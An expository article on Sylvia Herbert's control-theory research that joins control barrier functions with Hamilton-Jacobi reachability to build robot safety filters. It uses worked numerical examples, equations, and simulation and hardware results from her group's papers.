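# Sylvia Herbert's work joining control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

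## Safety filters, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Sylvia Herbert is a control theorist and assistant professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at the University of California San Diego, where she runs the Safe Autonomous Systems Lab. Much of her research concerns safety filters, software that corrects a robot's commands when they would lead to harm. She and her students and co-authors have connected two ways to build these filters, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which had developed largely separately.

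Herbert came from the reachability side and did her PhD at Berkeley under Claire Tomlin. In the abstract of a seminar talk, *Blending Theory and Tools for the Safe Control of Robots via Safety Filters*, she recalls that interviewers for faculty jobs kept asking how reachability compared with the very popular control barrier functions. She and her students spent her first couple of years on the faculty working out the answer. The Safe Autonomous Systems Lab's web page describes the wider aim as guaranteeing safe control efficiently, with methods that adapt quickly when the robot or its surroundings change. The abstract of Herbert's 2025 talk, *Constructing Neural Safety Filters for Autonomous Systems*, adds the practical motive that a filter is modular, so an engineer can attach one to a black-box controller. According to the same abstract, the difficulty is constructing a valid filter for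 a realistic, high-dimensional robot.

### A vehicle and a wall

A robot's nominal controller, which may be a hand-tuned autopilot, a neural network or a person with a joystick, issues commands to carry out a task without accounting for safety. The safety filter sits between this controller and the motors, and changes each command as little as possible while keeping the robot safe. To do this, it has to look ahead. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering fails to match a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state from which no steering can keep it there.

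A simpler case shows the same thing with numbers. A vehicle heads straight for a wall. Its state consists of two quantities, the distance z to the wall and the closing speed v. Its control u is the braking deceleration, at most 1 m/s² (negative values of u speed the vehicle up). The equations of motion are

ż = −v,  v̇ = −u,

where the dot means rate of change over time.

The vehicle has failed once z < 0. A constraint function, written ℓ, is a function of the state that is negative exactly in the failure states, so here we can use the distance itself, ℓ = z. It is a poor warning signal because it ignores speed. Full braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so the vehicle can stop in time only if z ≥ v²/2. At z = 4 m and v = 3 m/s, ℓ is well above zero, but the vehicle needs 4.5 m to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall two seconds later at 1 m/s.

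A filter therefore works with a safety value function h that measures the real margin. States with h ≥ 0 are labeled "safe" and form the function's safe set, even if the label is wrong. The label is right only if the set contains no failure state and is control invariant, meaning that the available control can keep the system inside it forever. The set z ≥ 0 is not control invariant, because it contains the doomed state (4, 3). The set z ≥ v²/2 is control invariant, and for an approaching vehicle it is the largest such set without failure states, which control theorists call the viability kernel. No controller can prevent failure from a state outside the kernel.

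### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) is a differentiable h for which some allowed control always keeps h from falling faster than a set rate:

max over u of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x).

Here x is the state and γ > 0 is the decay rate. The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of γh, but the linear form is common in practice. Under a controller that satisfies the inequality, h shrinks no faster than e^(−γt), so if it starts positive it never becomes negative. This lets h drop quickly far from danger but not at all at the boundary, where h = 0.

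Ames, Coogan and colleagues state the resulting guarantee in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the standard reference. If h is a CBF and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in that set. The controller also drives the system back if noise or modelling errors push it out. Earlier versions of the theory required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so the system could never reduce its safety margin. Ames and colleagues describe this requirement as stronger than necessary.

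The inequality turns directly into a filter. Given the nominal command u_nom, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the allowed u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x).

In most robot models, the control u enters the equations of motion linearly, so the constraint is linear in u. Because the objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can handle fast enough to run inside a control loop.

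Distance, the obvious candidate for h, fails because its rate of change does not contain the braking command. With h = z, ḣ = −v, so at any given state the constraint is either true for every u or false for every u. At the doomed state (4, 3) with γ = 1, the constraint is −3 ≥ −4, which holds whatever the vehicle does, so the filter would let it accelerate into the wall. With γ = 0.5 the constraint is −3 ≥ −2, which no command satisfies, so the program has no solution. The problem is general because forces affect positions only through speeds. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a model car on a race track, where the distance to the track's edge depends only on position and the controls therefore do not appear in its rate of change.

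A common fix is to build the rate of change into the function. For the wall this gives h₁ = ḣ + γh = γz − v, whose rate of change does contain u. With such a high-order barrier function, the constraint includes braking but not the limit on braking. With γ = 1, h₁ classifies (4, 3) as safe, but the filter, using the same γ again, then requires at least 2 m/s² of braking, twice the vehicle's maximum. Wang and colleagues found the same defect on the race track, where the high-order function's safe set included many states outside the true maximal safe set.

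The function h = z − v²/2 works. It is the gap that remains after a full stop. Its rate of change is v(u − 1), which is zero under full braking, so the condition is met for every γ. Finding this function required a formula for the stopping distance, which nobody has for most robots. Methods exist for particular classes of system, but there is no general method, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) lists this as a well-known drawback of the approach. Designers often settle for a candidate CBF, which they have not shown to meet the condition, or for a valid but cautious function. From here on, a function is valid if its safe set is control invariant and contains no failure states, and if some allowed control can always meet its filter constraint.

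### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the missing function from ℓ and the equations of motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial that Herbert co-wrote, presents it as a game between control and disturbance. The control steers the system away from failure, and the disturbance, which may represent wind, a slippery road or another aircraft, steers it towards failure. The value V of a state is the smallest ℓ along the trajectory from that state under the best control and the worst disturbance. The disturbance may depend on the control's current action but not on later ones. Real wind does not react to a pilot, but the worst possible gust could still occur by chance, and the guarantee has to cover it.

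Without disturbance, the value for the approaching vehicle is V = z − v²/2, so V(4, 3) = −0.5. If ice could reduce braking by up to 0.2 m/s², the value would become z − v²/1.6, and the vehicle would need 5.6 m to stop from 3 m/s.

Where no formula exists, a computer works backwards in time on a grid of states. With no time left to run, V equals ℓ at every grid point. Then, for each small step further back, the computer replaces the value at each point by

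V(x) ← min { ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(next state) },

with d the disturbance. In continuous time this rule becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, hence the name. The danger at the wall spreads outward through the grid as the horizon grows. At (4, 3), undisturbed, the value starts at 4 and falls to 1.5 with one second to run and to 0 with two. With three seconds it reaches −0.5, where it stays. Once the values have settled everywhere, the states with V ≥ 0 are the viability kernel, up to the error of the grid.

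The computation is heavy because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred points per variable, the wall problem needs ten thousand points and a robot with six state variables needs a trillion. Wang and colleagues used 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, for their five-variable car, and they put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables. Finer grids also require shorter time steps. Some systems can be split into smaller parts and solved separately, but this only works if the equations have the right structure. Bansal and colleagues report reachable sets for a ten-variable quadrotor model obtained this way.

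The computation also yields a controller, which always picks the command that raises V fastest or lets it fall least. Applying that command all the time keeps the robot from doing its task. For the wall, V̇ = v(u − 1) is never positive and reaches zero only at u = 1, so the optimal control is full braking whether the wall is 5 m or 500 m away. The usual remedy is to let the nominal controller run while V is positive and switch to the optimal control only at the boundary of the kernel. Reachability researchers call this least-restrictive control.

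Switching makes for rough driving. The filter does nothing to a vehicle coasting at 3 m/s until it is 4.5 m from the wall, then applies full braking. Disturbances make it worse. If the filter allows for ice but the road is dry, full braking works better than the worst case assumed, so V rises just above zero and the nominal controller takes over again. V then drops, the brakes return, and the cycle repeats many times a second, which is called chattering. Engineers can hold the safe control for a fixed interval each time it comes on, but Wabersich and colleagues point out that a short interval leaves the chattering in place and a long one may hardly let the nominal controller act. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), with Herbert as senior author, add in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that the switching law is vulnerable to errors in the numerically computed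 gradient of V.

### Two kinds of conservativeness

Control engineers call a filter conservative when it forbids safe states or safe actions, and the two faults need different cures.

One problem is that a valid CBF can have a safe set that is too small. Suppose a designer plans for half the available braking and chooses h = z − v². At a speed v of 3 m/s, this requires a clearance z of 9 m, although 4.5 m would be enough. Changing γ cannot restore the safe states that this h excludes.

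A filter can also restrict too much inside the safe set, even when that set is as large as possible. The table compares three filters that all use h = z − v²/2, so they have the same safe set. The nominal controller coasts (u = 0), and each entry is the braking in m/s² that the filter applies to a vehicle moving at 3 m/s.

| Distance to wall | HJ optimal control throughout | HJ switching at the boundary | Quadratic program, γ = 0.5 |
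|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 m | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 m | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decay rate γ sets how early the quadratic program intervenes. With γ = 0.5 it first brakes at 10.5 m, and with γ = 2 at 6 m. As γ approaches zero, the filter approaches the optimal control that brakes everywhere, and as γ grows, it approaches the abrupt switch.

Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end by a motor of limited torque. For six seconds the nominal controller alternated between full torque in each direction, which was meant to push the pendulum past its limits on angle and speed. The HJ filter intervened less than a simple switching filter, but its commands still chattered. The CBF filter removed the chattering, but its hand-chosen safe set was notably smaller than the HJ filter's. The HJ computation took about a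 minute on a laptop, and was this fast only because a pendulum has two state variables.

Each method therefore has what the other lacks. HJ reachability is a general way to construct the largest possible safe set while respecting control limits and allowing for bounded disturbances, but it lacks a good way to use the result while the robot runs. The barrier condition gives a smooth filter that a robot can solve in real time, once someone has provided a valid h.

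The simplest way to join the two methods is to use the reachability value function V as the barrier function h. Choi and colleagues show that this is sound wherever V, computed for an unlimited horizon, has a gradient, because some control always keeps V from falling and the barrier condition therefore holds for any γ. This is enough for the wall problem, where V is smooth. In general, though, V has kinks, so it does not meet the definition of a CBF, which requires a differentiable function. Others had already used reachability functions as barrier functions, but Choi and colleagues judged that the relationship was still not understood theoretically. To address this, they introduced the control barrier-value function, which HJ reachability computes with the decay rate built in.

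## Computing a control barrier-value function from scratch

A control barrier-value function (CBVF) solves the same worst-case problem as the reachability value V, except that margins further in the future get more weight. Choi and colleagues define it as

B(x, t) = min over disturbance strategies, max over controls, min over s in [t, 0], of e^{γ(s−t)} ℓ(x(s)).

Time runs from a negative t to 0, so the horizon is −t seconds long, and x(s) is the state at time s on a trajectory starting from x. When γ = 0, every weight is 1 and B equals V. When γ > 0, the weights grow over time, so a small margin several seconds ahead lowers the value less than the same margin now.

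If the vehicle starts 5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, full braking stops it after three seconds, 0.5 m from the wall, so V = 0.5. With γ = 1, that final distance is multiplied by e³, which gives about 10 m. The weighted distance is smallest at the start, where it is 5 m, so B = 5. If the vehicle starts 4.5 m away at the same speed, it stops exactly at the wall. The distance there is zero under any weight, so B and V are both 0.

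The weights are always positive, so they never change the sign of ℓ, and a trajectory's weighted margins are all non-negative exactly when it avoids failure. B is therefore non-negative at exactly the states where V is, and the safe set is the same for every γ. For a finite horizon, this is the set of states from which the control can avoid failure until time 0. It can be larger than the viability kernel. With one second left, for example, it includes the state (4, 3), even though failure from there is eventually unavoidable. In the wall problem, the safe set equals the kernel when the horizon is long enough.

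### The equation and the filter

On a grid, the computation needs one new factor. For a time step of δ seconds the update becomes

B(x) ← min { ℓ(x), e^{γδ} · max over u, min over d, of B(next state) }.

In continuous time it becomes a variational inequality, with B(x, 0) = ℓ(x) at the end of the horizon:

0 = min { ℓ − B, ∂B/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇B·f(x, u, d) + γB }.

Here f stands for the equations of motion. Removing the term γB gives the equation for V. Choi and colleagues prove that B is the only viscosity solution of the full equation, a generalised solution that may have kinks, and that B is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded. Standard reachability software can compute B, with the usual computational demands.

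Neither expression inside the braces can be negative. For the second expression, this requirement is the barrier condition with the worst disturbance included. The equation for V is stricter because it requires a control that keeps V from falling at all. The difference matters most where the function equals ℓ. There the optimal control for V never lets the robot come closer to failure, while the optimal control for B lets ℓ shrink at a rate of up to γℓ.

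The filter, which Choi and colleagues call the robust CBVF-QP, works like a CBF filter but with the constraint

∂B/∂t + min over d of ∇B·f(x, u, d) + γB ≥ 0.

If control and disturbance enter the equations of motion linearly and separately, the worst disturbance does not depend on u, so the code can compute it first and then solve a quadratic program for u. Choi and colleagues prove that this quadratic program has a solution within the control limits wherever B has a gradient. The high-order barrier function for the wall did not guarantee such a solution.

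### Simulations

The first test in the 2021 paper uses a mass that moves along a line, with its acceleration limited to ±0.5 and a disturbance of up to ±0.2 on its velocity. The mass starts at position 3 with velocity −1, and a simple feedback controller steers it toward a target point. Choi and colleagues ran the filter with γ = 0, 0.2 and 0.5 over a five-second horizon. Larger values of γ let B fall further, and the mass reached the target only with γ = 0.5. They then ran the test with no disturbance, with a constant disturbance of 0.1 m/s, and with the worst-case disturbance, and the mass stayed within the constraints each time.

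The other test uses a Dubins car, which drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. With γ = 10, the CBVF filter took the car around an obstacle to its goal with a smoother steering signal than switching control produced. The paper illustrates this with individual trajectories but does not measure smoothness.

Choi and colleagues also compared the CBVF filter with a CBF filter that used the infinite-horizon V as its barrier function. The CBF filter kept the car safe but never let it reach the goal, while the CBVF filter let it reach the goal within the horizon. They attribute the difference to the horizon, so we can learn little about γ from it. A car that has to stay safe only until the horizon ends may finish in a state from which it can't avoid a later crash. Choi and colleagues propose the finite guarantee for tasks that end, as when a legged robot needs to stay safe only until it reaches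 its goal.

### Two decay rates

The decay rate is used offline to compute B and online in the filter, and the two values can differ. Where B is below ℓ, the second expression in the variational inequality is zero, so B falls at the rate γB even under the best command. A filter with the same γ then allows only that command. A larger online rate adds slack of (online γ − offline γ)B, while a smaller one leaves no admissible command.

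The wall shows how much this matters. With an offline rate of 0, h = z − v²/2 and ḣ = v(u − 1), so the filter requires

u ≥ 1 − γ(z − v²/2)/v,

where γ is the online rate. The table gives the braking in m/s² that each filter demands of a vehicle coasting at 3 m/s, with a horizon of at least three seconds.

| Distance to wall | Offline 0, online 0 | Offline 0, online 1 | Offline 1, online 1 | Switching control |
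|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.6 m | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With both rates at 1, the filter does nothing until the vehicle is about 4.8 m from the wall, then brakes fully until the vehicle has nearly stopped. This is close to the switching control that the filter was supposed to improve on. The gradual braking comes from the difference between the two rates.

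Later work from Herbert's group sets the offline rate to 0. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) prove that any online rate at least as large as the offline one keeps the safe set invariant. The rate makes no difference on the set's boundary, because B is zero there and so is γB. They also note that a nonzero offline rate suits only finite-time safety, while a rate of 0 works for an unlimited horizon and lets the engineer choose any positive rate in the filter. Other groups take a similar approach. *ORN-CBF* (2025), for example, trains a neural network to reproduce the converged value function, computed without a decay rate.

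In *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023), Choi, Lee and colleagues, including Herbert, support half of this argument. They agree that a CBVF with a nonzero rate may become unbounded and discontinuous as the horizon grows. But they add that with a rate of 0, the function is bounded but can also be discontinuous, and its equation can have several solutions.

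A pencil balanced on its tip shows both problems. Suppose its tilt x follows ẋ = x, with no control, and it fails when |x| > 1. Take ℓ = 1 − |x|, cut off at −1. With γ = 0 and an unlimited horizon, V is 1 when the pencil is perfectly upright and −1 at any other tilt, however small. With γ > 0, V has no lower bound at those other tilts. The constant function −1 also solves the stationary equation for γ = 0, although it is negative even for the upright pencil, which is safe. An offline rate of 0 is therefore the better choice for lasting safety, but the computation still has to converge to a usable function.

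Wang and colleagues mention the common remedy of giving later margins less weight instead of more to avoid the discontinuity. Choi and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that this makes the function useless as a barrier. From any state where the system can stay safe forever, the weighted margin shrinks towards zero, so the function is zero throughout the safe set and has no slope for the filter to use.

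Their own solution works backwards in time. They start from a set C and compute its inevitable forward reachable tube, the states that trajectories can reach only by first passing through C. The weight e^{γt} now shrinks further back in time, and the resulting function is bounded, continuous and the only solution of its equation. It also satisfies the barrier condition wherever it has a gradient. However, the designer must already know a set C inside the viability kernel, and the method is no longer designed to find the largest safe set.

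The tube can also have corners through which trajectories inevitably escape. It has two when C is circular and the system is a mass with acceleration limited to ±1. Choi and colleagues therefore train a smooth neural network whose safe set contains the tube. Training took about half an hour on this two-variable problem. The rate of change at the learned boundary should never be negative, and its lowest value was −0.0002. They leave larger systems to future work.

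A third option is to keep γ adjustable in the value function itself. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, also from Herbert's group, trained a neural network to approximate the CBVF over a one-second horizon, with γ as an extra input. An operator can then change γ without retraining. They tested the filter on three small wheeled robots that drove towards separate goals at a constant 0.4 m/s:

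| γ | Goals reached per minute | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 29.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 30.6 | 1.8 |

Raising γ from 0 to 0.5 more than doubled the number of goals, while raising it further to 1 mostly added collisions. Each row averages only five minutes of driving. In theory γ does not affect the safe set, so the extra collisions probably come from errors in the learned function, which matter more when the robots drive closer to the set's boundary. More than half of the collisions at γ = 1 happened outside the region on which Kim and colleagues had trained the network.

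### States with no gradient

Like V, a converged CBVF can have kinks, where the gradient used in the barrier condition does not exist. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025) warn in *Viscosity CBFs* that requiring the condition to hold only almost everywhere is too weak to guarantee safety, even though the kinks of a Lipschitz function take up no volume in the state space.

A corridor that narrows to a point shows why. A vehicle moves forward at 1 m/s and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s, so ẋ = 1 and ẏ = u, where y is its offset from the centre line. The walls meet at x = 1, and the candidate function is h = 1 − x − |y|. Anywhere off the centre line, steering towards the centre keeps h constant, so the barrier condition holds for every γ. It fails only on part of the centre line, which has no area. Yet every vehicle that enters at x = 0 crashes within a second, because even one that steers to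 the centre line cannot stop before the walls meet.

Hirsch and colleagues replace the missing gradient with a test from the theory of viscosity solutions. For any smooth function φ that touches h from above at a state, the barrier condition must hold there with the gradient of φ in place of the gradient of h. A continuous function that passes this test at every state with h > 0 is a viscosity CBF. In the corridor, φ = 1 − x touches h from above along the centre line and falls at a rate of 1 whatever the vehicle does. The condition becomes −1 ≥ −γh, which is false once h is below 1/γ, so the candidate fails the test.

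Other kinks are harmless. If a vehicle can pass a pole on either side, its value function may have a sharp valley where both sides are equally good. No smooth function can touch the bottom of that valley from above, so the test imposes no condition there.

The main theorem concerns continuous, non-negative functions h, which is hardly a restriction because a designer can replace negative values with zero. For such an h and a given decay rate, Hirsch and colleagues prove that four statements are equivalent:

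1. h is a viscosity CBF.
2. h is a viscosity solution of a particular time-independent Hamilton-Jacobi equation.
3. A CBVF computation that starts from h, used as the constraint function, returns h for every horizon.
4. From any state with h > 0, and for any factor θ below 1, some control signal keeps h above θe^{−γt} times its starting value at all later times t.

The fourth statement describes the property engineers want from a barrier function. The theorem shows that viscosity CBFs are exactly the continuous functions with this property, so no weaker definition would be enough. The third statement gives a way to check a candidate, because the computation leaves a valid one unchanged. The results also cover general increasing functions of h in place of γh. An ordinary HJ computation, with a rate of 0, leaves h unchanged exactly when h is a viscosity CBF for all of these functions. This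 fits the practice of computing with a rate of 0 and choosing the rate later.

Dropping differentiability also makes more safe sets available. No differentiable CBF can certify the open unit square, for example. The maximum of two viscosity CBFs with the same decay rate is also a viscosity CBF, so a filter can use the union of their safe sets. The minimum is not guaranteed to be one. The corridor function is the minimum of 1 − x − y and 1 − x + y, each of which is a valid CBF for one wall alone, but steering away from one wall means steering towards the other. Hirsch and colleagues also prove that if a sequence of viscosity CBFs converges locally uniformly to a non-negative function, the limit is a viscosity CBF.

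The question remains open for a CBVF computed from ℓ. The functions at finite horizons are generally not viscosity CBFs, so the result on limits does not apply to them. Hirsch and colleagues expect the limit, when the computation converges, to be a viscosity CBF for the largest control invariant set, but they leave the proof to future work. Their model also has no disturbance, although robustness to disturbances was one of the aims of the 2021 formulation. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a suitable control signal exists but does not specify which command a quadratic program should issue at a kink. The 2021 paper suggests using a generalised gradient there, but its proof that the filter always has a solution covers only states where the gradient exists.

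## Refining an existing barrier function, offline and while the robot runs

An HJ computation normally starts from ℓ, but engineers often have something better to hand, such as a formula from a simplified model or a trained neural network. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, start from this candidate CBF and let the computation correct it. Their algorithm, refineCBF, has four steps:

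1. Evaluate the candidate h⁰ at every point on a grid of states.
2. Wherever h⁰ exceeds ℓ, lower it to ℓ, so that no failure state counts as safe.
3. Repeat the HJ update, with a decay rate of 0, until the values stop changing.
4. Use the result in the quadratic program, with any positive γ.

This is an ordinary HJ computation except for the starting function. The 2022 paper omits the disturbance d to simplify the notation, but Tonkens and colleagues include it in their 2026 proofs.

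The cautious candidate for the wall problem, z − v², assumes half the available braking. At 6 m and 3 m/s its value is −3, although the vehicle can stop with 1.5 m to spare. Updates that cover one second raise the value to −0.5, two seconds to 1, and three seconds to the correct 1.5. At 4 m and 3 m/s, where the vehicle cannot avoid the wall, the value rises from −5 to −0.5 and goes no higher. The refined function therefore correctly labels the first state safe and the second unsafe.

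### What a warm start can recover

Starting an iterative computation from a good guess is called a warm start. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, worked out what it does to an HJ computation while Herbert was still at Berkeley. After updates that cover T seconds, the value of a state x is

h(x, T) = min over disturbance strategies, max over controls, of min { smallest ℓ(x(s)) for s in [0, T], h⁰(x(T)) }.

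A state therefore counts as safe if the control can avoid failure for T seconds and finish inside the candidate's safe set. An ordinary computation uses ℓ(x(T)) in place of h⁰(x(T)). Because step 2 ensures that h⁰ ≤ ℓ, no trajectory can have a higher value than in the ordinary computation, so the warm-started value function never exceeds the ordinary one. If the warm-started computation converges, its safe set lies inside the viability kernel.

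Like V, the converged function meets the barrier condition wherever it has a gradient. As with ordinary HJ reachability, the theory does not establish how long convergence takes.

The result can be smaller than the kernel. Suppose a robot works in two rooms with no door between them, and the candidate's safe set covers part of only one room. A robot parked in the other room is safe, but it can never reach the candidate's safe set, so the value there stays negative however long the computation runs. If the candidate equals −1 everywhere, every update returns −1 and the safe set stays empty.

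Herbert and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the starting function is at or above the true value V at every state. The update leaves V unchanged, and a higher start can never give a lower result, so the warm-started function cannot end below V. It cannot end above V either, so it ends at V.

This condition holds when a known system gets harder to keep safe, for example because a drone picks up a package or the wind strengthens. The old value function is then at or above the new one, and starting from it gives the exact answer. When the problem gets easier, the old function may be too low, and the computation could get stuck. Herbert and colleagues had to look hard for such cases. The computation got stuck when the starting function's slopes were wrong everywhere, but it converged to the exact answer from a function made of randomly placed circles.

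They also timed the method. The first three rows below are for a mass moving along a line, and the last is for a ten-variable quadcopter model split into three smaller systems.

| What changed | Harder, from ℓ | Harder, warm start | Easier, from ℓ | Easier, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure states | 6.4 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Control limits | 6.5 s | 6.0 s | 6.8 s | 6.1 s |
| Disturbance | 21.4 s | 7.7 s | 6.0 s | 11.7 s |
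| Quadcopter mass and wind | 3.7 h | 2.8 h | 0.68 h | 0.67 h |

Herbert and colleagues report that the warm start is 1.6 times faster, which is about the average for the four harder problems. The average over all eight cases is about 1.2, and in two of the easier problems the warm start was slower. Even then, a robot can safely use each intermediate function before the computation finishes, because it lies between the old function and the new true value. An ordinary computation starts by labelling everything outside the failure set safe, and is wrong until it has nearly converged. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), a follow-up from Herbert and others, used warm starts to update a robot's safe set as its information about disturbances, control limits or obstacles changed.

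### Four simulations

Tonkens and Herbert tried refineCBF on four kinds of candidate. In each case it recovered the viability kernel or a close approximation from inside.

The first barrier function was valid but cautious. In this example, a car on cruise control is set to drive at 24 m/s behind a slower car, and the barrier function comes from a formula for safe following distance that ignores friction. Because friction helps the brakes, the formula is safe for the real car but requires too much distance at high speed. With the refined function, the car held its set speed for longer before the filter slowed it. Tonkens and Herbert also tried stopping the computation early. The partly refined function still kept the car safe, but a computation started from ℓ and stopped early did not.

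For a Dubins car, they replaced a straight-edged obstacle with an ellipse. The resulting candidate function depended only on position, like the distance to the wall, and was no use in a filter. After refinement, the function also depended on heading, and the filter steered the car around the obstacle to its goal.

The third system was a drone moving in a vertical plane between a floor and a ceiling. To get a candidate, Tonkens and Herbert took the common approach of linearising the equations around hovering flight, designing a stabilising controller for the linear model, and using a function that certifies its stability. The model had six state variables, but they dropped horizontal position and velocity for the refinement, leaving four. With the original candidate, the drone crashed in one task and could not reach a safe goal in another. The refined function fixed both problems.

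The last example was an inverted pendulum with a backup controller, which performs a fixed emergency manoeuvre. Under a backup CBF, a state is safe if this manoeuvre brings the system to a known safe region within a set time. The resulting safe set is valid but usually small, and checking it online requires simulating the manoeuvre. Tonkens and Herbert computed the backup CBF's value once on a grid, then refined it to enlarge the safe set.

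These are all example trajectories. They show that refinement can repair several kinds of candidate, but the paper gives no failure rates.

### Using a half-refined function

A robot that adapts while it runs has to use functions that are still changing. Tonkens and Herbert argued that this was acceptable because every iteration is at least as safe as the last; their slides put it as "Becomes safer with every iteration". By the theorem behind this claim, each state's new value is at most the larger of its current value and its true value V. If the theorem held, a state with a negative value from which the robot cannot avoid failure could never be given a positive value.

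Tonkens and colleagues stated in 2026 that the standard update does not guarantee this. When the update starts from an arbitrary candidate barrier function, the safe set can grow to include unsafe states.

A constructed example, which is in neither paper, shows how. A state x drifts to the right at speed 1 with no control, and failure begins at x = 10, so ℓ = 10 − x. Every state below 10 eventually fails, so the viability kernel is empty. The candidate h⁰ = 1 − |x − 5| wrongly labels the states from 4 to 6 safe. It correctly labels x = 3 unsafe, with a value of −1. But in two seconds the state drifts from x = 3 to x = 5, where the candidate's value is +1, without failing. Updates that cover two seconds therefore change the value at x = 3 from −1 to +1. Both numbers in the theorem's bound are negative there, so the new value violates the bound and the theorem is false as stated.

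The error is in a lemma that treats each state in isolation. For a state whose value is too high, the proof uses a time when the ordinary computation gives that state the same value, and concludes that both values fall from there. At x = 3 the ordinary value is 10 − 3 − T, which reaches −1 at T = 8 and keeps falling. The warm-started value also starts at −1, but rises because the states just to the right have higher values.

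Two weaker guarantees still hold. A non-negative value after T seconds of updates means that the control can avoid failure for T seconds, as it can at x = 3. And if the candidate's safe set is control invariant and free of failure states, every later safe set is too, because each of its states can reach a region where the system can stay forever. The second guarantee applies to the cruise control and pendulum simulations, whose candidates were valid from the start, but not to the Dubins car or the drone.

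### Shrinking before expanding

Tonkens and colleagues restore the guarantee with a two-phase version called SafeAdapt-refineCBF. They count false positive states, meaning states that the function labels safe but that lie outside the viability kernel. The first phase puts h(x) in place of ℓ(x) in the HJ update, so that values can only fall:

h(x) ← min { h(x), max over u, min over d, of h(next state) }.

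The safe set can only lose states, so no new false positives appear. If this phase converges, the remaining safe set is control invariant and contains no false positives. The algorithm then switches to the standard update, which can expand the set again, and the guarantee for valid candidates now applies. In practice, it switches when values change by less than a small tolerance.

The table applies both updates to the drifting state.

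| Time covered | Safe set, standard update | Value at x = 3 | Safe set, shrinking update | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 to 6 | −1 | 4 to 6 | −1 |
| 1 s | 3 to 5 | 0 | 4 to 5 | −1 |
| 2 s | 2 to 4 | +1 | only x = 4 | −1 |
| 3 s | 1 to 3 | 0 | empty | −1 |

The standard update moves the error to the left, but the shrinking update removes it. The first phase leaves the cautious wall candidate z − v² unchanged, because full braking never lowers its value. The second phase then enlarges the safe set as before.

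While the robot runs, the algorithm returns to the shrinking phase whenever control limits tighten, disturbance bounds grow or a new obstacle pushes ℓ below h somewhere. It also immediately lowers h to the new ℓ. Ordinary refineCBF continues with the standard update and offers no guarantee until it converges again. The two-phase version performs somewhat worse because the robot must work with a smaller safe set for a while. Tonkens and colleagues intend it for surroundings that change occasionally, with time to recover in between, not for ones that change continuously.

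The guarantee covers only the labels, and the robot may already be in a state that has just become unsafe. If a vehicle is moving at 3 m/s when an obstacle falls 4 m in front of it, it is in the doomed state (4, 3), and a correct label can't prevent the collision. Even where the robot could still escape, the filter may not get it to safety in time, because it treats the latest h as final and omits the barrier condition's term for change over time. Adding that term makes the filter stricter, but then no command within the control limits may satisfy it. Tonkens and colleagues also suggest temporarily directing the nominal controller towards the nearest state in the current safe set. Neither measure guarantees that the robot returns to safety.

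### Tests on robots

In *Validation of Refining Control Barrier Functions for Hardware Applications*, a master's thesis that Herbert supervised, Cusson-Nadeau (2023) tested refineCBF on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. The robot had to cross a 2 × 2 m arena to a goal behind a simulated crowd, which dispersed in stages. Its minimum speed was 0.1 m/s, so it could not stop. Cusson-Nadeau made three hardware runs in each of three scenarios. With ℓ alone as the barrier function, the robot reached the goal but frequently entered forbidden states. With refineCBF, it reached the goal with slight violations in some runs. When the crowd never dispersed, the robot kept bouncing off the edge of its safe set and crossing it slightly, even in simulation. Cusson-Nadeau attributes this to delays, the coarse grid and, on the real robot, differences between the model and the robot. The obstacles only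 receded, so the safe set never had to shrink in response to one.

The 2026 trials include changes that make the robot's situation more dangerous. In the first, a wheeled Jackal robot drove towards a goal behind a stack of blocks, and after three seconds the top block fell into its path. The robot running refineCBF backed up and found another way round. Tonkens and colleagues show one run and report that the outcome was highly consistent across five trials.

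The other two trials use a small quadcopter. In one, a hanging obstacle is hidden behind a larger one, and the initial function assumes that unseen space is free. In the other, the quadcopter flies through a narrow passage where a fan blows it towards a wall. Tonkens and colleagues used SafeAdapt-refineCBF in the fan trial and fitted bounds on the wind beforehand. They think the uneven airflow may have caused the single failure.

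| Change | Trials | Successes with adaptation | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden obstacle | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fan wind | 10 | 9 | 0 |

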